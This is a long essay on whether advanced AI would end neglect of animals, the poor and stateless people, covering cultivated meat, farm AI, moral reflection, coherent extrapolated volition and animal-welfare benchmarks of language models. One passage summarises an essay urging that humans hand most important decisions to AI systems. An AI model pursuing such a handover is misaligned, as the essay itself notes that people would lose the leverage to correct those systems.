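Hannah Moulange and William McAuliffe reviewed the cultivated meat industry in Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026). Annual investment fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. One company, Believer Meats, won US approval and built a plant able to make 12,000 tonnes a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. A widely cited 2021 analysis estimated that cultivated meat would cost $37 a kilo even if companies produced 100,000 tonnes a year. Companies now report much cheaper ingredients, but most of these figures come from firms that need to attract investors.

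Equipment for producing cultivated meat is getting cheaper too. The company Vow built a 20,000-litre bioreactor for under $1 million. But the industry is starting from almost nothing. At current productivity, making 0.3% of the meat the world is expected to produce in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the pharmaceutical industry.

AI is well suited to some of the remaining problems. The cells grow in a liquid with many ingredients, and a company that can afford to test only 100 of 1,000 possible recipes can use AI to pick the most informative ones. The company can also use AI to simulate how cells will behave in a larger tank before paying to fill one. Rethink Priorities found few published examples of companies using AI in these ways, mainly because the necessary data is expensive to produce and companies keep what they have secret. Moulange and McAuliffe suspect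 that AI has more to offer cultivated meat than ordinary farming, which has fewer unsolved technical problems. But they could not say which would gain more, because ordinary meat producers have far more data and money.

There is no obvious way for AI to remove legal bans on cultivated meat. Eight US states have banned its sale, and more than a fifth of Americans live in a state that forbids selling or producing it. Italy and Hungary have also banned it. No cultivated meat is on sale yet in the European Union, where any four member states that together have more than 35% of the population can block a product's approval. Bans might not last for decades if cultivated meat became much cheaper and cleaner than farmed meat, but a more successful product would also give farm lobbies more to fear.

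*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) points out that as many as two billion people might not eat cultivated meat unless it is halal. An international body of Islamic jurists approved cultivated meat in May 2025, but on conditions that companies' production methods don't yet meet.

Distaste for cultivated meat may be easier to overcome than surveys suggest. In an experiment that Rethink Priorities describes, researchers gave people two ordinary burgers and told them one was cultivated, and people rated that one higher. However, a friendly tasting in a laboratory is very different from a weekly shop, and companies would probably have to label the product.

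McKay (2026), in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, illustrates how the obstacles could combine by assuming a 95% chance that AGI solves the science, an 85% chance that factories can produce the meat affordably, a 50% chance that regulators speed up, a 40% chance that political opposition eases and a 70% chance that consumers accept the product. The chance of all five is about 11%. McKay offers these numbers as an example, not a forecast, and multiplying them this way tends to understate the chance of success. The same political change might both end the bans and speed up the regulators. If it always did, the separate 50% would drop out and the result would double to about 23%. The steps can also happen at different times, since a country that bans cultivated meat this decade can allow it in the next. There might also be no regulators after superintelligence.

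None of these forecasts estimates the number of animals affected, which matters a great deal because one beef cow yields more meat than a hundred chickens. Replacing beef would therefore spare few animals per tonne of meat. Cultivated meat is most likely to replace expensive products such as beef, and least likely to replace chicken and shrimp, which are cheap to produce and come from far more animals. It could take a large share of the market while most farmed animals remain on farms. It also would not end the farming of animals for fur, pets or laboratory research.

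### Farms run by AI

While alternatives improve, farmers are using AI to raise animals more efficiently. Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?*, an earlier newsletter by Bollard, describes a Microsoft system that helped a shrimp producer raise its output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimp more closely. An IBM system calculates the best weight at which to slaughter pigs. Other systems could reduce suffering, including one that detects chickens' distress calls and another that prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush her piglets.

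Farmers can use the same sensors to keep animals healthier or to pack more of them into a barn. Bollard told Patel that packing twice as many animals into a barn pays even if another 10% of them die. If a barn holds 20,000 chickens and 5% die early, the farmer has 19,000 to sell. With 40,000 chickens and 15% early deaths, the farmer has 34,000. An AI system that spots infections could reduce deaths at either density, but it would also allow the farmer to add still more birds. The surviving chickens might be healthier but have less room to move.

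Bollard wrote in the newsletter that animals' bodies would always limit how much more efficient AI could make factory farming. This was partly why he was pessimistic about the near term but more hopeful about the long run. He has since suggested that AI might find ways to push animals' bodies further while keeping them alive. Breeders have already done this with broilers, so his later worry seems sounder.

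Animal farming could continue even after the economic reasons for it are gone. Xia (2025), in *Transformative AI and Animals*, imagines a society where nobody has to work for a living. Meat companies could stop claiming to feed the world and instead present themselves as guardians of heritage. They might also keep their land and political allies. With robots doing the work, few people would ever see inside a farm, and they could easily stop thinking about what happens there. Xia notes that this indifference could also help, because a small group of committed people may be able to replace the farms without much resistance if hardly anyone cares where meat comes from.

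### Wild animals

Most animals are wild, and new foods that replace meat would not help them. Demand for meat does not cause their troubles, such as hunger, parasites and cold, so people would have to decide to help them.

Humans have occasionally helped wild animals on a large scale. Western European governments rid most of the region of fox rabies by scattering baits that contained vaccine. This spared many foxes a horrible death, but the governments did it mainly to protect people and livestock. Advanced AI might make it possible to vaccinate wild animals against many diseases, or to limit births so that fewer young starve, but this won't happen as a side effect of economic growth if only the animals benefit.

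Growth may also reduce the number of wild animals, by replacing their habitats with cities, mines and data centres. Whether that would be good depends on whether their lives are worth living. Simon Eckerström Liedholm is a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports research on wild animal welfare. He thinks wild animals' lives are somewhat more likely than not to be bad overall, but he is very uncertain.

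Eckerström Liedholm estimates that if AGI goes well for humans, there is about a 30% chance it also goes well for animals. That would require animals' good experiences to outweigh their bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than today. He expects a successful AGI to adopt values close to those of an average person now, who accepts factory farming and rarely thinks about suffering in nature. If AGI arrives within 5 to 25 years, advocates will also have little time to change those values. But a society that stayed open to new values might use its wealth and leisure to extend concern to wild animals.

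The worst outcomes involve other planets, where people who love nature might use AI to create forests and seas full of wild animals. For anyone who thinks preventing suffering matters most, the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. At best, people would end all animal suffering on Earth, but they could fill an enormous number of planets with more suffering animals.

### The debate over AGI and animals

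In March 2026, EA Forum users voted on whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals. Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, let voters decide what "AGI" and "goes well" meant. The forum posted the final vote as an image. One user, Steven Rouk, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side, with many people choosing "mostly disagree" or "slightly agree" and hardly anyone choosing "mostly agree".

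Many of those who disagreed argued that industrial technology has made most people better off but has also made factory farming possible, and they expected this pattern to continue. Erich Grunewald replied that ordinary meat may be close to its best possible taste and price, while substitutes have far more room to improve. He expected the harm to animals to peak and then fall, as he thinks the harm to workers did after the early Industrial Revolution. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because those workers could strike, which animals cannot do.

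Other voters disagreed about what the question meant. Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings. The first is that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. He doubted this, because developers may simply teach AI the values that people had in 2025. The second is that animals are likely to do well, for whatever reason, in a world where AGI has gone well for humans. This is easier to believe, since such a world would probably be rich and technologically advanced, and might have little use for farms.

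Jim Buhler objected to crediting AGI with ending factory farming, because if the alternative is an AI that kills everyone, factory farming would end in that case too. He voted 0% agreement, but he didn't think AGI would go badly for animals either. He thought there were too many considerations on each side for anyone's estimate to be better than chance.

Among participants who gave numbers, Tristan Katz put the chance of a good outcome for animals at 20%, while Michael Dickens and Aidan Kankyoku put it at about 70%. The voters were a self-selected group with an unusual interest in both AI and animals, so their opinions are weak evidence about the future. But such wide disagreement is a reason not to rely on the optimistic answer. Kankyoku drew that conclusion despite his 70% estimate, because he considered a 30% chance of disaster for animals high enough to justify working on the problem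 directly.

### Would people give more if they were far richer?

For human poverty, the optimistic argument, which MacAskill and Moorhouse set out in their Forethought essay, relies more on generosity than on new products. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first did, and a tenth adds almost nothing. Helping others doesn't lose its value so quickly, because the thousandth child someone saves from malaria matters as much as the first. On this argument, people would spend more of each extra dollar on others as they get richer, and even someone with only a weak wish to do good would eventually give away almost everything.

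An example, which is not from the essay, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an extra dollar spent on yourself gives you satisfaction of 1/*c*, where *c* is what you already spend on yourself in a year, and a dollar given away always gives you one millionth. You would then spend the first $1 million each year on yourself, because that is where 1/*c* falls to one millionth, and give away anything above that.

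| Yearly income | Spent on yourself | Given away | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

Billionaires give away far less than they could afford to. MacAskill and Moorhouse put their total wealth at around $16 trillion. If it earned 5% a year after inflation, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without getting any poorer. They give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. People in rich countries generally may even give a smaller share of their income to charity as wealth rises.

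The 5% return is an assumption, and much of the wealth consists of shares that founders keep in order to control their companies. Some billionaires also plan to give most of their money away later or leave it to charity when they die. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the figure as only weak evidence. Still, these points don't easily explain the gap between 6% and the roughly 98% that the example predicts for an income of $50 million. Many people probably have selfish wants that don't run out, such as power or being richer than a rival. Future technology could add more. Someone might want another thousand years of bliss as much as the first thousand, or want galaxies for the pleasure of owning them.

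Even unselfish spending may not reach the neglected. A donor might pay for an opera house, a cathedral or a planet covered in wild forest. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic causes in future. That share may still be less than half, and it may not go to the right causes.

But a small share could be enough for the world's poorest people. Giving each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty the full $3.00 a day would cost about $890 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. The actual cost would be lower, because they already have some income and a dollar buys more in poor countries. If billionaires' incomes grew a thousandfold and they still gave 6%, they would give $50 trillion a year, and less than a fiftieth of that would cover the cost. Abundance therefore offers much more hope for ending extreme poverty than for helping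 chickens, because donors can end much of the harm of poverty with money alone, without asking anyone to change what they eat.

### What aid and poverty suggest so far

The record of foreign aid is less encouraging. Rich donor countries gave about a third of one per cent of their national income in 1970, the year the United Nations set a target of 0.7%. They gave about the same share in 2024, though their income per person had more than doubled. Total aid rose with their economies, which is consistent with the more modest version of the argument, but the donors did not become more generous as their own needs became easier to meet.

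Governments can also cut aid while their countries are richer than ever. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and Britain announced it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Britain's decision fits the theory that people care less about outsiders when they feel threatened. A rich country in an AI arms race might make the same choice.

Extreme poverty has fallen greatly since 1990, mainly because hundreds of millions of people in China, India and elsewhere earned more by moving from farms into factories and services, or by growing more on the land they had, rather than because of aid. This is the best evidence that economic growth can help the poor without the rich becoming more generous. But it worked because employers and customers wanted what poor people could produce, so we can learn little from it about how generous donors and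 governments will be once AI produces the same things more cheaply.

Money also does little for people whose main problem is their legal status. Granting a stateless child a nationality costs a government almost nothing, but Kuwait, a rich country, still withholds it from many of its stateless Bidoon. For prisoners, wealth could even make things worse. After the 2008 financial crisis, several American states shortened sentences or released people early, partly to save money. A rich state with robot guards would have less reason to do that.

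## Whether better reasoning would widen moral concern

Wealth and new products may not end the neglect, but people could still end it by changing their minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay, compares the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Superintelligent advisers might do it well. They could find gaps in arguments, explain what a lame chicken probably feels, and answer objections for as long as anyone raised them. The hope is that, with this help, people would see that they never had a good reason to ignore animals or distant strangers.

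Better reasoning would help neglected people and animals only if people reflected on their values with an open mind, came to care about more beings as a result, and then acted on their conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt each step.

### The case for hope

Many moral disagreements are about facts. Two people who both want fewer murders can disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murderers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) also lists self-interest, prejudice and lack of imagination among the possible causes of disagreement. Good advisers could correct factual mistakes and point out prejudice. Self-interest might also matter less if cheap substitutes for animal products meant that people had little to give up by admitting that chickens suffer.

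People's basic values may also be more alike than they seem. Some Buddhist texts and the *Analects* of Confucius contain versions of the Golden Rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), and very different societies prohibit lying, stealing and killing people. These rules mostly concern how people treat each other, so they are a better starting point for arguments to protect neglected people than for arguments to protect animals.

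The evidence that animals can suffer is growing, and it has already changed some laws. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed about 300 studies for the British government and found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs are sentient. Parliament then included them, along with lobsters, in a law about how ministers should consider animal welfare when they make policy, but the law did not ban boiling lobsters alive.

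Arguments about consistency have also persuaded people. Rachels (1998), in *The contemporary debate*, calls Singer's *Animal Liberation* perhaps the most conspicuous case of a philosophical work starting a social movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, a growing number of philosophers argue that no difference between humans and other animals justifies denying animals moral consideration. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested such arguments on university students. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and others read and discussed one on charity. Meat then fell from 52% to 45% of the first group's campus food purchases, while the other group's share hardly changed. The effect was modest, but it came from one article and one class discussion, and a superintelligent adviser could continue the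 conversation for years.

Philosophers remain divided over eating meat. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 48% thought it was ordinarily permissible, and about 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on moral agreement, because people have been doing moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time.

### Choosing advisers who agree

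Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to use AI advisers in the same way. A farmer could pick one that assumes only humans matter, and would then get excellent advice on other questions but not on whether to keep hens in cages.

Many people may not want to know what they would think after long reflection. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after thousands of years of careful thought you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would reject the exercise as senseless, assume it would not change their views, or regard their more reflective selves as alien.

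Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, gives the extreme example of a pastor who asks an AI system how contact with AI will affect his congregation. The system answers that its members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and it recommends content filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. AI can also write the community's novels and teach its children calculus without mentioning evolution. If nobody needs a job, members lose little by isolating themselves, and if medicine stops ageing, the same elders can remain in charge. In the year 3000 the community might still be teaching that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. Shlegeris thinks people who enjoy following arguments wherever they lead wrongly assume that everyone does. A devout man whose AI told him that his faith was unfounded would probably switch to another AI.

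The discussion under *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* applies this to meat. A man may be attached to the idea that his chicken lived happily in a pasture and "had one bad day". Even if a superintelligence told him that cultivated meat is just as good, he might refuse it. If the chicken came from a crowded barn, he might be content with an adviser that never told him.

Isolated communities would not always be bad for animals, since Jains could use the same methods to remain vegetarian for a thousand years. Most people who eat meat may also be easier to persuade than the congregation, because they don't build their lives around meat as it does around its faith. But they can avoid the argument without filters or monitoring, by never asking about chickens.

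Developers could train AI systems to encourage reflection. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill favours systems that help users examine their values and consider how their choices affect others, without promoting one moral view. This might work on people who have never thought about the subject, but those who already know they don't want to could choose a different system.

### Where reflection leads

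Moral convergence means that people who began with different moral views come to agree after getting good information and reflecting on it. Agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good may not mean that people are close to convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims can all want them. People may also come to agree because they are under pressure to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. People who can live in isolation, or who no longer need to trade with their neighbours, would feel less of this pressure.

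Above all, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in how they reason could lead them to very different views as they reflect more. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that reflection would not eventually lead people to the same views. Whether it would depends partly on what morality is.

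According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, careful reasoners might discover them, much as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. This is the best reason to expect agreement, but agreement would help chickens only if chickens do matter morally. If Peter Carruthers is right that animals have no direct claims on anyone, better reasoning would spread that view instead.

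According to moral anti-realism, there are no such truths to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on one version, subjectivism, in which what is right depends on what a person wants, or would want after ideal reflection. People can then reason without mistakes and still disagree, because facts and logic leave many choices open. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these choices "free parameters", and they include how much to trust intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far to follow an argument away from one's initial beliefs. For example, a man who loves dogs and eats pigs may decide that he has been inconsistent. He could become consistent by giving up pork or by caring less about dogs.

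Philosophers call the process of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together "reflective equilibrium". *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* concludes that this process probably does not bring everyone to the same view. *An Alternative to Relativism* suggests that thoughtful people might never fully agree about whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and painlessly, however much they learned.

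In one of the best-known studies of such disagreements, published in 1954, the philosopher Richard Brandt learned that Hopi children in Arizona sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. Hopi adults did not object, though many white Americans would have. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds don't feel pain, and found none. He concluded that the two groups differed in their basic attitudes. Critics such as Michele Moody-Adams doubt that an outsider can understand another society's beliefs well enough to be sure of this. Brandt also compared the views people held at the time, so his study can't show what either group would have thought after much more reflection.

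### An example: two societies

Suppose two societies, Highland and Lowland, read the same research on hens. Highland starts out 90% sure that hens suffer (odds of 9 to 1), and Lowland 1% sure (odds of 1 to 99). Each study's results are three times as likely if hens suffer as if they don't, so each society should triple its odds after every study.

| Studies read | Highland's confidence that hens suffer | Lowland's, if it reads the studies as Highland does | Lowland's, if it thinks the studies show only reflexes |
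|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 71% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 1% |

Ten studies are enough to bring the two societies' views together if both societies interpret the evidence in the same way. In the last column, Lowland thinks that a hen without feelings would behave exactly as the hens in the studies did, so the studies don't change its view. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) makes the general point that people who share all their evidence may still disagree if they have different ideas about what causes what.

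Now suppose both societies accept that hens suffer, but Highland gives a hen's pain 0.5 times the weight of the same pain in a person, while Lowland gives it 0.001 times. Further study of hens won't settle which weight is right. If both societies come to believe that species makes no difference in itself, their principles might lead both to a weight of, say, 0.8. If each decade of debate closes a fifth of the remaining gap between each society's weight and 0.8, Highland will be at 0.77 after a century and Lowland at 0.71. But if Lowland decides that loyalty to one's own species needs no justification, it may stay at 0.001 while Highland moves towards 0.8, leaving the two further apart than they began.

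So reflection leads them to agree if they interpret the evidence alike, neither starts out completely certain, they share a principle for deciding how much pain counts, and they debate for long enough.

But they don't have to agree exactly. Suppose better barns would spare hens 100 hours of pain for every hour of equally bad discomfort they cause people. Anyone who gives a hen's pain more than 0.01 times the weight of a person's should want those barns. If Lowland shares Highland's principle, the weight it gives hens' pain reaches 0.16 in the first decade, so it can start building then.

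This makes MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument less discouraging for neglected groups than it first appears. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, and note that even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which kinds of minds and experiences are best. Ending the worst treatment of hens, or giving stateless people a nationality, needs much less agreement. Lowland's loyalty to its own species could still prevent it from helping hens, but would be no reason to deny stateless people a nationality.

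### Knowing better and doing nothing

People who conclude that they have treated others badly may still carry on doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is a particular danger if moral realism is true, because the moral truth might be strange or very demanding. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that anyone who really believes an action is wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the moral truth. Others, called externalists, hold that someone can sincerely believe an action is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, so everyone could learn the moral truth without changing how they act. Under anti-realism, people are more likely to want to follow their own moral views, but less likely to agree with each other about what is right.

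Schwitzgebel and Rust's (2014) survey of American professors provides some evidence about the gap between moral belief and action. In the survey, 60% of ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the professors outside philosophy said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a difference that may be due to chance. The students in the later experiment did change what they bought, so arguments can affect behaviour, but arguments seem to change opinions more than behaviour. The gap should shrink if acting on moral beliefs becomes easier.

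Advice may also be too hard to understand. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought might make no sense to them today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest would have to take the conclusion on trust, and few people trust moral experts that much.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also expects people to disbelieve or ignore moral advice from AI when it conflicts with what they want. The essay concludes that humans should eventually let AI systems make most important decisions, once the systems have shown themselves to be trustworthy, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. Handing over these decisions would avoid the problem of weak human motivation, but people would lose the leverage to correct the systems, and whether the systems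 cared about chickens would depend heavily on how developers had trained them.

### Acting on what humanity would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different way around the problem, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If people won't reflect, or won't follow their own conclusions, a superintelligent AI could work out what they would have concluded and act on that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the idea with a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Similarly, the AI would model what every living human would want if they knew everything it knew, had time to consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act where these wishes agree. Nearly everyone would want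 not to be killed, so the AI would prevent killings, but it would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) lets people benefit from second thoughts they haven't had yet. Yudkowsky suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. With CEV, they could have asked it to do what they would want if they were wiser.

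Yudkowsky considers CEV much too difficult for the first advanced AI, and *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the idea, predicts that it will almost certainly never happen. But anyone who wants a powerful AI to follow humanity's considered values would still have to decide whose values to include.

Arbital argues that a minority could protect animals under CEV, because the AI would not simply count votes. It might give everyone the same amount of influence and let them put more of it toward the issues they care about most. Suppose 10% of people would put half their influence toward ending factory farming, and the other 90% would put a hundredth of theirs toward keeping it. The minority then wins by 5 to 0.9. This assumes that most people would care little about keeping the farms. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* suggests that some people might, on reflection, want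 to live a pastoral life with real, unmodified animals until the end of the universe.

A small, cruel minority could exploit a similar system. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in one version, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the negotiations fail, there is a 99% chance of a future worth +1 and a 1% chance of a future worth −100, for an average of −0.01. The majority would be better off accepting a future worth nothing, so the cruel minority could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough not to use that version.

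He had also considered that 90% of people might happily keep artificial people as slaves, even after reflection. In his solution, the AI works out the considered wishes of those who contributed to the project and lets them approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of anyone's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. This could protect hens too, but only if the contributors cared about them.

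### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start from the wishes of all living humans and leave out other animals, partly because people may be wrong to think that animals matter. Including animals from the start would make that possible mistake permanent. If animals do matter, people's considered wishes should protect them anyway. He also worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that animals might outvote people and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals.

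His most important reason is fairness between people. Some people don't care about animals, and they might object if the programmers gave extra influence to the views of those who do. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence on animals' behalf. Including every living human is also a simple rule that people might agree on without conflict, and animals can't support the project or threaten to oppose it.

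Small children and uncontacted tribes can't do so either, but Yudkowsky includes them. He argues that it would be unkind to ignore living people merely because they are powerless, that they will have to live in the resulting future, and that their relatives might take offence. The first two reasons also apply to hens. A commenter on the Arbital page adds that people could propose rules other than equal weight for living humans. A rich person might want weight to depend on present influence, while someone with many children might want to include future generations.

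In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that leaving animals out of the group whose wishes an AI follows is unjust in the same way as leaving out some humans. An AI could, for example, follow only the considered wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough reflection, men might decide to treat women as equals, but hardly anyone would want women to depend on that. Moret thinks it is even riskier to make animals depend on humans, because people tend to care less about beings unlike them and already treat billions of animals terribly.

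Moret would therefore have the AI extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including artificial ones if any exist. The AI would add new beings only once they existed, because if it counted everyone it expected to exist, it could make its task easier by creating vast numbers of minds whose wishes were easy to satisfy. Some beings might have strange or violent wishes, but Moret argues that the victims' wish not to suffer would far outweigh these.

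This proposal answers Yudkowsky's point about fairness better than his point about strange wishes. A hen that understood everything a superintelligence knows would have little in common with any real hen, so it is hard to say why its conclusions should count as the real hen's. Moret notes that ordinary humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, but a person at least has moral views to start from. It might be simpler to have the AI give weight to a hen's interest in avoiding pain without asking what she would think about ethics. Animals vastly outnumber people, so under either approach, most people would probably reject the plan if each animal counted as much as a person.

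Moret sees this danger too. If someone tried to include animals, people who strongly prefer a human-only system might react in a way that leaves the animals worse off. An AI that almost worked as intended could also be worse than one that ignored animals. It might create huge numbers of digital minds because it valued them, but fail to notice that they were suffering. A mistake in its code might make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted. Moret concludes that there are strong reasons to include all sentient beings if we could do it successfully, but that it is unclear whether we should try.

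People whose views are poorly recorded face another version of the problem. CEV would include every Rohingya refugee, but the AI would have to find out what each of them values. It would have far more evidence about the values of a professor who has published for forty years than about those of a woman who has never learned to write and whose language has few books. If the AI filled the gaps with what it knew about other people, it might include her but treat their values as hers.

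Current language models don't reliably predict how discussion changes people's views. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares simulated discussions with real ones. On a logic puzzle, the simulated groups agreed more than the human groups had. In a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, they agreed less, and the models changed their opinions less than the students did. The classroom comparison involved only 20 students, and future systems should be much better. Still, the errors went in opposite directions, so developers can't fix them by assuming that people always agree more, or always agree less, than a model predicts.

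Better information might also remove a view that people want to keep. If a people regard their valley as an ancestor, an AI could treat this as a factual mistake and conclude that they would favour a dam if they were corrected. They might reply that they never meant the belief as a claim about biology, but the AI would learn this only if someone asked them. Arbital warns that people allowed to inspect the results of CEV would be tempted to overrule whatever they disliked, and suggests letting a single person look and answer only yes or no. That person could stop an obvious disaster, but would probably not notice that the AI had misunderstood the people of one valley.

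## Whose interests AI systems are built to weigh

Developers have to decide how their AI systems treat chickens, refugees and everyone else, even though nobody can yet work out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. More than a billion people already use these systems. If AI takes over much of the work of companies and governments, the concern for neglected groups that developers build into it could matter more to those groups than the sympathy of ordinary people.

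### How values get into a model

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and it picks up the attitudes of the people who wrote it. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use, are in English. The Rohingya script had no standard computer encoding until 2018, so Rohingya speakers have contributed very little text in their own language. Chickens can't write, so a model learns about them from what people write, much of which is recipes.

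Small additions to a model's training text can change its behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that 2,700 synthetic documents about compassion for animals raised a model's scores on tests of compassion, and that the effect survived later training. The model also became more compassionate towards people, though the documents never mentioned people. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes concern for one neglected group carries over to another, but a developer could presumably use the same method to make a model more callous.

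Developers then have human raters compare pairs of answers, and train the model to give the kind they prefer more often. When OpenAI introduced an early version of this method in 2022, it relied on about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive Alignment* that the method favours no particular values. The model learns whatever preferences the raters have, so stateless people could influence it if someone hired them as raters, but animals could not because they cannot rate answers.

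Finally, developers write principles for the model to follow. In one common technique, the model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the developer trains it on the results. This is the easiest stage to include beings who can't write text or rate answers, because a drafter only has to add a line about them. But the drafter has to think of it, and companies that later build products on the model add their own instructions, known as a system prompt.

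### What models say about animals

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or for goose liver. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They called statements about fur wrong most often (49%) and statements about meat least often (28%), much as people in Western countries do. Newer models were no more critical. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements wrong.

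The 34% is hard to interpret, because a perfect score would require a model to say that wearing leather is wrong, which most people deny. The study's comparisons with people are more informative. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism, American adults averaged about 3.6 and the seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when asked which of two sinking boats to rescue, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults or children showed.

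A third task suggests an explanation. It described a human and a chimpanzee dying of the same disease, with enough medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental abilities, every model showed no preference between them, whereas people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee. So the models may give less weight to species than people do, and more to intelligence. That would disadvantage chickens, and also some people. When choosing between two humans, nearly all the models favoured the one with greater mental abilities, much more strongly than people did. A hospital system with this preference could discriminate against people with severe cognitive disabilities. Jotautaitė and colleagues caution that the models may have focused on mental ability only because the question drew attention to it.

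AnimalHarmBench tests whether the advice that language models give makes harm to animals more or less likely. Kanepajs and colleagues collected 1,850 questions from Reddit, generated another 2,500 about different animals, and used language models to judge the answers. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, answers about elephants and dolphins were more protective than answers about rodents, shrimps and sardines. The most harmful answers concerned invertebrates that people use for food or materials, such as silkworms. Gemini models often refused to help with harmful requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet readily gave detailed advice.

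These judgements depend heavily on what counts as harm. A recipe for chicken soup makes harm to chickens slightly more likely, but few people would call providing one a safety failure. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* instead tests how models reason about animals. Sentient Futures argues that other feedback is especially unlikely to correct blind spots about animal welfare. If a model keeps insulting Muslims, some of them will complain, but animals can't complain for themselves. Advocates can complain on their behalf, and Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* publicly ranks the leading models to put pressure on their developers.

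### What models do when animals are in the way

A model can write kindly about animals and still choose options that harm them when it acts for someone. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models as travel agents. In one scenario, the customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the choices include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five outings that harm no animals. Across 13 such scenarios, choosing at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each did so only 19% of the time.

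Comparing the models with random choice makes them look worse than they are, because the researchers designed the harmful option to be the closest match to the customer's request. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too. In a second condition, the system prompt described a travel company that favours trips good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, and every model avoided harm more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently recognise the harm, but most gave it little weight without the company's prompt.

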